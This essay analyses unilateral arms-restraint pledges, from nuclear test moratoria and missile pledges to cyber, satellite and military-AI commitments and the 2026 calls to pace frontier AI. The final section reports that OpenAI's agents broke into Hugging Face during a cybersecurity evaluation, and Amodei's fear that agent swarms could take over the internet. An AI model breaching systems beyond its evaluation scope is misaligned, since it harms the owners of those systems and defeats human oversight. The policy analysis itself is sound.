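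American officials who had worked on the Initiatives told Koch that they still considered them a success. They had been willing to make the cuts alone and had not expected such a full response, so even incomplete Russian compliance was a gain. The US Senate seems to have been less satisfied. When it approved the New START treaty in 2010, it required the president to seek negotiations on verifiable reductions in tactical weapons. In 2013 President Obama suggested a joint declaration to cut long-range warheads by about a third, partly because a declaration would avoid another Senate vote. Russia refused to consider lower limits unless the two sides also dealt with missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

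### Comparing 1969, 1985 and 1991

Bidgood and Revill compared the Initiatives with Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons and Gorbachev's 1985 test moratorium. They found that governments often act alone because a problem is urgent or joint action is out of reach, and that they then struggle to convince the rival they are sincere. The way a leader announces the step affects how the rival interprets it. The response may come late or take an unexpected form, as it did after the 1969 and 1985 steps. Domestic politics, the wider state of relations and the leaders' experience also influenced the outcomes.

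They suggest that unilateral initiatives are more likely to succeed once the development or production of weapons has reached a plateau, which is their most useful finding for predicting when restraint might work. The three cases fit this best if both sides have to reach the plateau. In 1969 only the United States had lost interest in biological weapons, and in 1985 only the Soviet build-up had slowed. By 1991 both governments were ready to stop building.

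Other conditions were also favourable in 1991. Both governments wanted to save money and were worried about loose warheads, and their leaders were on good terms. With three cases and so many possible causes, nobody can tell which were essential. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that three American and Soviet examples limit how far anyone can generalise, and they offer their findings as hypotheses.

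Bidgood and Revill conclude that a rival will interpret a unilateral step correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists. This is a problem for the method, because governments are most likely to need such steps when trust has broken down and they cannot negotiate. Bidgood and Revill are not hopeful about new nuclear initiatives at present, because the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals and some are enlarging them. They expect a better opportunity when money and political support for those programmes level off.

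## 1992 to 2026: nuclear limits kept without a treaty in force

Between 1990 and 1996 the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States, France and China each carried out a last nuclear test, and no public evidence proves that any of them has tested since. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which was supposed to make the halt permanent, has never entered into force. The halt has instead depended on national moratoria, which have lasted about ten times as long as the halt of 1958 to 1961. Two later Russian pledges, each meant to preserve the limits of a lapsed missile treaty, have been much more fragile.

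### Five countries stop

The Soviet Union was the first to suspend nuclear tests. A protest movement in Kazakhstan pushed the government into closing the Semipalatinsk test site and announcing a one-year moratorium in October 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025). France suspended its tests in April 1992.

Gorbachev had failed to persuade Reagan to stop testing in 1985, but this time Congress responded. Members of both parties introduced a bill to halt American tests and attached it to a large spending measure, which President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed in October 1992. The law stopped tests for nine months, allowed up to 15 more before October 1996, mainly to improve safety, and then banned them unless another country tested. The last American test had taken place on 23 September. Icecap, a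 joint test with Britain, was nearly ready in Nevada but never went ahead. Bush vowed to overturn the law but lost the election that November. Bill Clinton extended the halt in July 1993 and never carried out any of the 15 permitted tests.

The halt survived further tests by China and France. China had made no promise and tested again in October 1993. France resumed in 1995 under a new president, Jacques Chirac, and set off six bombs in the Pacific before stopping for good in January 1996. Neither Washington nor Moscow responded with tests. Both could wait because they had already tested far more than China. The United States had carried out 1,030 tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China's total was only 45 when it finished. China set off its last bomb in July 1996 and began a moratorium. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) celebrated the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary this summer.

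### The treaty in the background

Diplomats were negotiating the CTBT during these last tests. In 1995 the Clinton administration decided that the treaty should ban even the tiny "hydronuclear" explosions that Los Alamos had carried out in secret during the first moratorium. Negotiators set the limit at a self-sustaining chain reaction, a limit that the 1958 pledges had not defined.

The UN General Assembly endorsed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3 in September 1996. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States, China, India and North Korea, have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States. It remains a signatory and says it will not test unless the United States does (Rusten 2026, *Preserving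 the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*).

The halt is therefore only partly a case of reciprocated unilateral restraint. Under international law, a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while waiting for it to take effect. In 2016 the five powers stated publicly that a nuclear test would defeat the purpose of the test-ban treaty. But until that treaty enters into force, nobody has a right to send inspectors to a suspicious site.

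### What the monitoring network can detect

The treaty's other legacy is a global network of sensors, run from Vienna by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). By February 2026, 307 of its 337 planned facilities had been certified. They detect seismic waves, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. Because member states share the data, a smaller country doesn't have to rely on American or Russian claims about nuclear tests.

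The network can detect an explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere, according to the *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). That is roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield, and a tenth of the five kilotons that the Geneva experts aimed for in 1958. The network detected all six North Korean tests. It may detect much smaller explosions at old test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier explosions. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites two specialists at the Livermore laboratory who estimate that the limit at such sites is a few tons or less.

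In 2002 the US National Academy of Sciences assessed what a country could learn from tests of different sizes. Its findings for countries with long testing experience, which the Arms Control Association reproduces, look like this in simplified form:

| Yield | Could the country hide it? | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 tons | Probably | Safety checks, and confidence in a simple bomb of about 10 tons |
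| 0.1 to 10 tons | Probably | Confidence in a simple bomb of about 100 tons |
| 10 tons to 1–2 kilotons | Sometimes | Trials of small, compact weapons, and part of the work on a hydrogen bomb's first stage |
| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | Unlikely | Full trials of some first stages and of low-yield hydrogen bombs |
| Over 20 kilotons | No | New hydrogen bomb designs |

The tests that are easiest to hide are mostly the least useful. The middle row is a possible exception, because a country might conceal such a test by decoupling it, which means exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. In Albert Latter's theory, this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, but the largest reduction on record is a factor of 70, in salt, and the likely factor in hard rock is 20 to 40. A 500-ton explosion in hard rock would then look like one of 12 to 25 tons. But the testing country could not be sure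 beforehand how well its cavity would work.

### Substitutes for testing

The United States has developed other ways to find the kind of faults that worried Thorn and Westervelt. In subcritical experiments, which the CTBT permits, scientists use conventional explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They feed the results into computer simulations and compare the simulations with data from past tests.

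Substitutes for nuclear testing seem to work for existing warheads. The US energy and defence secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that the country has no technical or military need to test. Brandon Williams, who runs the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, told senators in 2025 that he "would not advise" testing. Substitutes are less helpful for new weapons. A 2012 National Academies study concluded that even experienced nuclear powers would need several multi-kiloton tests to deploy strategic weapons with designs outside the range they had already tested.

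The countries that tested most have a reason to prefer the halt. Experts told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that if those countries resumed testing, others would follow and could catch up. Rusten thinks China would gain more from resuming tests than the United States or Russia would, but that China is very unlikely to go first.

### Has anyone tested?

North Korea is the only country known for certain to have tested a nuclear weapon in this century, most recently in 2017. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998 and then declared moratoria, which have lasted through several crises between them. The Indian tests also met the condition for lifting the ban on testing in the 1992 American law, but the United States still didn't test.

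The allegations against the larger powers concern very small explosions. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was "probably" not following a zero-yield standard. When a reporter asked whether Russia was carrying out nuclear tests that broke this standard, he replied that it had "the capability". Russia denied the charge, and the American government has not published evidence for it.

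The accusation against China is more specific. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. He added that China had been preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. A colleague, Christopher Yeaw, later gave the time of the alleged test and a seismic magnitude of 2.75. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests.

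The CTBTO first said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later, Floyd (2026) confirmed two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but said the data were too weak to show what had caused them. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a small signal from the Lop Nur region, where China used to test. Its compressional waves were strong relative to its shear waves, which can point to an explosion. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded it, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the claim. American officials may have other intelligence, but what they have made public does not establish that China tested.

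### Trump's call to resume

At the end of October 2025, hours before meeting Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump announced on social media that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion, so it was unclear what he meant. Within days his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the US tests would be "noncritical", the American Institute of Physics reported. President Putin told his officials to prepare options for resuming nuclear tests, and his spokesman said Russia would test if the United States did. China repeated its commitment to its testing moratorium. At the UN that autumn, the United States cast the only vote against an annual resolution supporting the test-ban treaty.

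The administration has continued to threaten to resume nuclear testing. In February 2026 Yeaw said that an "equal basis" did not mean a return to enormous atmospheric explosions and that China and Russia had set the standard, according to ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*. Salem's *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (2026) reported that in August he argued that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume. But the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, that September, said the administration had taken no active steps towards an explosive test this year. Kimball campaigns for the treaty, so he would have had good reason to publicise any such steps.

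The United States has since worked on detecting nuclear tests. On 30 September the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to spot low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). The explosion imitated a decoupled nuclear explosion, according to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the administration was pressing for the US and China to visit each other's nuclear sites.

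The Arms Control Association estimates that the United States would need at least 18 months to resume nuclear testing with a simple demonstration, and three years or more to conduct a test that yields useful data. Other countries would probably notice the preparations. In 2023, commercial satellite images showed new tunnels and roads at the American, Russian and Chinese test sites. But all three governments keep their sites ready as a precaution, so digging alone doesn't show that a government has decided to test.

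### Russia's missile moratorium, 2019 to 2025

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. On 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it was leaving, because it believed Russia had deployed a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729. The next day Russia pledged not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region of the world until American ones appeared there.

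NATO dismissed the offer. If Russia had already deployed the 9M729, as the alliance maintained, a mutual promise not to deploy first would have left only Russia with such missiles. Russia insisted that the missile's range was legal. It had displayed the missile that January, a form of demonstrative verification, but most NATO governments ignored the event, according to the analyst Dmitry Stefanovich in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study. Displaying a missile is also poor evidence of its range. In October 2020 Putin said there were no 9M729s in European Russia and offered mutual inspections. The United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine.

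Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. By then the United States had tested missiles of this type and sent some abroad temporarily. Russia had also stretched its own promise by firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024. Stefanovich argues that a launch is not a deployment, and that Russia deployed the Oreshnik only in December 2025, in Belarus. That is a defensible reading of the text, but it would probably have done little to reassure people within the missile's range.

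He believes the pledge slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, but acknowledges the argument that Russia held back because it could not build the missiles any faster. Either way, Russia and NATO never agreed on whether the missiles covered by the pledge were already deployed, so NATO had nothing to reciprocate.

### New START's limits after February 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would stay within the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, provided the United States did the same.

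This offer was easier to accept than the missile moratorium because both sides knew the limits and had already built their forces around them. Washington still turned it down, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). When the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). Later that month, an American official said, apparently about this deal, "I know of no such agreement" (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*).

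In March Stefanovich thought both countries were still informally observing the limits, more or less. It is not publicly known whether they still are. The six months ended in August with no dialogue under way, and a source told Kommersant that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In July a Russian envoy had already complained that Washington was ready to use its spare capacity for extra warheads, according to Russian state media (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). In September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they announced no arms control talks and set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*,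 2026).

Each country can still use satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile, and both have missiles that could carry more warheads than they do now. Without inspections or an exchange of figures, either side could exceed the warhead limit for some time before the other was sure of it. The two governments had a similar problem with tactical warheads after 1991, although this time they share definitions.

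### Why the test halt has lasted

The most visible difference between the test halt and the two missile pledges is the sensor network, but it probably matters more that the United States has not needed to test since 1992. Gorbachev's earlier moratorium was fairly easy to monitor, and Reagan still refused to join it because he wanted to test.

In the repeated game described earlier, with a payoff of 5 for cheating and 3 for restraint, the pledge failed once detection took seven periods. If the payoff for cheating is only 3.2 and the other numbers stay the same, restraint survives a lag of 22 periods. A halt on something that neither side much wants can therefore last despite poor monitoring. Large explosions are the most tempting nuclear tests because they are the most useful, but they are also the easiest to detect. Loading extra warheads beyond New START's limits is useful too, but hard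 to see.

The test halt also benefits from including China, even though adding countries might make cooperation harder. China was not party to either missile treaty, and American officials worried that limits shared only with Russia would constrain the United States while China built up its arsenal. The test halt has also survived violations by weaker countries. North Korea's six tests did not provoke any other country to test.

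The norm against testing is harder to measure, but it shows in what governments say. Trump promised to test on an "equal basis", Putin said he would test only to keep up, and China accuses Washington of inventing an excuse to test. Each evidently expects the country that tests first to be blamed, and the 188 countries that have signed the test-ban treaty would be a large audience. Russia's missile moratorium had no comparable audience, and NATO thought Russia had already gone first.

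A government can get around this norm by accusing a rival, without proof, of having already tested, and then presenting its own test as a reply. Explosions too small for the network to identify are therefore politically dangerous even if they have little military value. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. Neutron readings could show whether an experiment had set off a self-sustaining chain reaction. The three governments could arrange this without waiting for the treaty, but the checks would cover only the experiments they declared.

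## 2015 to 2026: pledges on cyber theft, satellites and military AI

In September 2015 the United States and China promised not to sponsor the theft of companies' trade secrets by hackers, even though such theft can be hard to detect. A company may not notice that its secrets have been copied, because the originals are still on its computers, whereas instruments can pick up a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away. Governments have since made pledges about satellites and military AI, and some of these are much easier to check than others.

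### The 2015 promise on trade secrets

American companies had complained for years that Chinese state hackers were stealing their designs and business plans to benefit Chinese competitors. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military hackers with spying on six American organisations in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) says these were the first such charges against a state's hackers. On 1 April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order that allowed the Treasury to freeze the American assets of anyone responsible for serious theft by hacking. On 16 September, days before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington, Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" and threatened countermeasures. Chinese police reportedly arrested a handful of hackers at American request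 before the visit.

The two presidents announced their understanding on 25 September. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. Each promised timely answers when the other asked for help with an investigation. They also set up a hotline and a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue. They did not agree on inspections or a penalty for cheating.

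The promise was narrow: it left both governments free to spy for national security, so it would not have covered the theft of US government personnel records on more than 20 million people, which American officials blamed on Chinese hackers that year. The word "knowingly" gave each government an excuse if freelance hackers were responsible. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted the point. Even so, Rollins and colleagues thought China appeared to have accepted for the first time that commercial spying differed from spying for national security.

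By Obama's account, the United States did not steal trade secrets for its companies, so only China had anything to stop. Washington therefore could not threaten to respond in kind, as it could with nuclear tests, and had to threaten sanctions instead. Obama kept that threat in reserve. At the joint press conference, he asked, "Are words followed by actions?" (The White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). The two leaders spoke separately but had settled the terms beforehand, so their pledge resembled the Clinton-Yeltsin announcement of 1994 more than the exchange of 1991.

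### What security companies counted

The best-known measurements come from FireEye, an American company that investigated break-ins for its clients. In June 2016 it published a study of 72 groups it suspected of operating in China or in China's interests. It attributed 262 successful attacks since early 2013 to these groups, 182 of which affected American organisations, according to SecurityWeek. Intrusions fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, China Watch Canada (2016) reported. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall over the previous two years at 90%.

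But the hacking of companies did not stop. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported attempts against seven technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge, starting the day after it. FireEye found that 13 of its 72 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan between the pledge and June 2016, according to CIO's *FireEye*. These cases don't prove that China broke its promise. A hacker inside a company's network may be looking for military secrets, which the pledge did not protect, and investigators can't always tell what the hacker's employer wanted.

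Another weakness of FireEye's figures is that they come from organisations that had discovered a problem and hired the company to investigate it. A change in its clients could have affected the count, although probably not by 90%. Hackers who had learned to avoid detection would also have disappeared from the figures, just as if they had stopped.

### Why the break-ins fell

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. That timing counts against giving the pledge most of the credit, but it fits American pressure quite well, since the Justice Department had brought its charges that May. FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* cites three developments that coincided with the decline: "unprecedented action" by the US government, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and political and military reforms in China.

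Xi's reforms might have reduced the hacking regardless of what Obama did. Xi was fighting corruption in the armed forces, which made it riskier for officers to steal secrets for companies on the side. At the end of 2015 he moved the military's cyber units into a new organisation, the Strategic Support Force. China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, took over more of the spying on foreign companies, often through contractors. Rollins and colleagues noted that some observers had doubted from the start that the pledge reflected the military's intentions.

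Better concealment probably accounts for some of the decline too. SecurityWeek described the remaining attacks as fewer but more focused and calculated, and a few well-chosen thefts can do as much damage as many careless ones. American prosecutors later said that in about 2014 a group known as APT10 began breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems in order to reach those firms. Outside researchers did not describe the campaign in detail until 2017, after it had run throughout the period in which FireEye recorded its steepest falls.

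But concealment cannot easily explain why security companies saw more Chinese hacking elsewhere, since better-hidden hackers should have been harder to detect there too. NDTV reported that CrowdStrike had found Chinese groups attacking Russian and Ukrainian military targets, Indian political groups and the Mongolian mining industry. The Russian company Kaspersky Lab saw a surge of attacks on Russian government agencies and technology firms. One group, Mirage, seemed to have ended a series of attacks on the American energy sector.

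This shift in targets is the best evidence that Chinese officials chose to put less pressure on American companies. The timing suggests they did so mainly because of the criminal charges and the threat of sanctions. The pledge probably helped by giving Xi a respectable way to accept a limit he had already begun to observe.

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior adviser at the US National Security Agency, said publicly that China was violating the agreement. The following month the Justice Department charged two men with taking part in the APT10 hacking campaign on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said such hacking broke the 2015 promise. China denied it. By then the two countries were in a trade war, which the Trump administration had justified partly by accusing China of stealing technology. The threat of economic penalties had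 helped produce the pledge, but it gave China less reason to keep its promise once Washington was imposing penalties anyway.

### The pledge not to blow up satellites

On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight from the Earth's surface to a satellite without entering orbit first. Five months earlier, Russia had used one to destroy one of its own old satellites. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their spacecraft in case the debris hit the station.

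Debris is both the main reason to stop these tests and the reason that a rival can see them. Fragments travel at several kilometres a second, so even a small one can wreck a satellite. At low altitudes, traces of air soon slow them until they burn up, but higher up they can circle for decades. The four satellites that countries destroyed with missiles between 2007 and 2021 left very different amounts behind:

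| Country and year | Approximate altitude | Fragments large enough to track |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,000 |
| United States, 2008 | 250 km | About 170 |
| India, 2019 | 280 km | About 130 |
| Russia, 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,500 |

The American military and some private companies run radars that track objects as small as about ten centimetres across, so they can detect the cloud of fragments left when a satellite is hit. The United States announced the Russian anti-satellite test on the day it happened, and Russia confirmed it the next day. Verifying the test required neither inspectors nor the kind of seismic analysis used to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes.

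The pledge covers only what radar can readily confirm. A country can still fire a missile past a satellite or at an empty point in space and learn much of what it would learn from a hit. In July 2014 China carried out a test that it described as missile defence and the United States described as a non-destructive test of an anti-satellite weapon. The same interceptor can often do both jobs, so outsiders can't easily tell which one a country is practising.

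The United States gave up very little by making the pledge. It had last destroyed a satellite in 2008, with a ship-based missile defence interceptor, and it kept those interceptors and continued to test them against missiles. The pledge also did not forbid attacks on satellites in wartime. The United States operated more than half of the world's working satellites in 2022, so it had more to lose from debris than any other country.

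In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on every country to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. By late 2023, 37 countries had made the pledge, including every member of the European Union. This was an impressive diplomatic result, but it achieved less as arms control because the United States was the only one of the 37 that had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile.

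Russia and China objected that the United States was ruling out tests it no longer needed while keeping the weapons. They wanted a treaty, and had proposed one in 2008 that would ban weapons in orbit and the use of force against satellites. The United States rejected their draft because it had no means of verification and would have let countries keep developing ground-based anti-satellite missiles. Each side's proposal would have restricted the other's programmes more than its own. Russia and China also have a military reason to keep the option of attacking satellites, since American forces depend heavily on them for communications, navigation and targeting.

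No country destroyed a satellite with a missile in the first three years after Harris's announcement. That is weak evidence of restraint, because only four such events had occurred in the previous 15 years. At that rate, three years without one would happen by chance almost half the time. Sarah Erickson, in an annex to the study by Bidgood and Revill, nevertheless sees the national pledges as a foundation for wider cooperation. She suggests further UN resolutions, regular reports and voluntary exchanges of information to make the separate pledges look more permanent.

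### Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the American account, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's account included the same point. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments in 2022, so China's agreement was the new element.

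The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries remain free to use AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets or advise a president who has only minutes to respond. A leader who orders a launch because a computer has wrongly reported an attack would still meet the statement's standard of human control.

Even the decision to launch can be hard to define. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the country's leaders. The officers would still have given the final order, but their authority to do so would have depended heavily on software.

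Biden and Xi also agreed that their countries should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way, without defining either word. The nuclear promise probably required no change in policy, since neither government was known to be planning to let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons.

### The Shenzhen understanding, 2026

Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he described the agreement as a rule that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

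These descriptions differ in scope. A rule about every military decision would cover a drone choosing whom to shoot, but under a rule about launching major operations, an officer could approve an attack and leave thousands of drones to pick their own targets. Bessent did not define "major". He also spoke of humans being "involved", which is weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi had affirmed for nuclear weapons. Someone who approves a computer's recommendations every few seconds is involved but may have little control.

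Trump was vaguer still, telling NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

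Neither the Lima statement nor the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, includes any way to check compliance. Adding one would be very difficult. A satellite can photograph a missile launcher but cannot show whether an officer or a program gave the order to fire. Either government could demonstrate its procedures to the other, but a software update could remove the human approval step immediately afterward, and the other government might find out only during a war, if at all.

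For now, both pledges may survive without checks because countries have little temptation to break them. Commanders generally want to keep control of their forces, especially nuclear ones. The temptation could grow if AI systems begin to win battles by acting faster than people can approve their decisions. A country that insisted on human approval would then be at a disadvantage against one that had quietly abandoned it. The temptation would be greatest during a war, when neither side would have much reason to worry about its reputation.

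Neither pledge limits AI development. The United States and China can train models as powerful as they like and use them for intelligence, planning and cyberattacks, as long as a person takes part in the decisions the pledges cover. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition".

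The two leaders did have a forum for discussing broader limits. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), they had agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November. But on the day they met in Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

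## 2023 to 2026: calls to slow frontier AI and the politics of answering them

Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to slow its own frontier AI development. Such offers have come mainly from American AI companies and their employees, who have been more willing to endorse a slower pace than to slow down alone.

### Promises made and loosened, 2023 to early 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. The signatories wanted a pause that covered every important developer and could be verified by outsiders, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. No leading developer paused,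 and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

Governments asked the companies for less and had more success. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, guard them against theft and share information about risks. None of these promises limited how fast they could work. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI of China, promised to define an intolerable level of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This was a promise to stop in certain circumstances, but each company set its own threshold and decided for itself whether a model had reached it.

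Some companies later loosened their promises to hold back. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Anthropic had promised in 2023 not to train models beyond certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Both companies had made their restraint depend on what their rivals did, as most Cold War leaders had in their pledges, and if every company sets that condition, none will hold back first.

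### What companies did and what they endorsed in 2026

In 2026 the appeals became more frequent and two companies acted, but their actions were much smaller than the policies they supported.

| Date | Action | Policy endorsed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees signed a statement | US support for tools to slow the whole frontier | Any slowdown would be collective |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training | None | None |
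| 12 September, Amodei's essay | Anthropic promised access for outside evaluators | Slower progress, agreed among democracies and then with China | None for access, but slowing down depended on others |
| 12 September, replies | OpenAI promised the same access | Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported pacing | Not specified |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | None | None |
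| 30 November, Amodei's second essay | Anthropic took first voluntary steps towards its proposed rules | US legislation, including speed limits | None for the steps, but a law would bind competitors too |

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), drew signatures from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories feared that companies would soon automate AI research itself and that progress would then be too fast for anyone to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, explained in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist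 of a smaller company, Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a unilateral two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

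Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, he believed, researchers could use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly.

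Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets evaluators report on whether a company is keeping its promises but does not slow the company down. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) said that Amodei had "announced" a precautionary slowdown, which overstates what Anthropic had promised.

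Amodei also ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both countries to test models before release. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a country with 1,000 missiles can still deter a rival that secretly builds another 100, but a country that slows its AI research may have no similar margin of safety if its rival cheats.

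He wrote that without China's participation, American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead before Chinese developers overtook them. A six-month lead, for example, would allow six months of delay in total. After that, the companies would have to speed up again or accept falling behind.

Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals endorsed the essay the same day. Musk, whose AI company now belongs to SpaceX, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them, though his chief scientist had signed the July statement.

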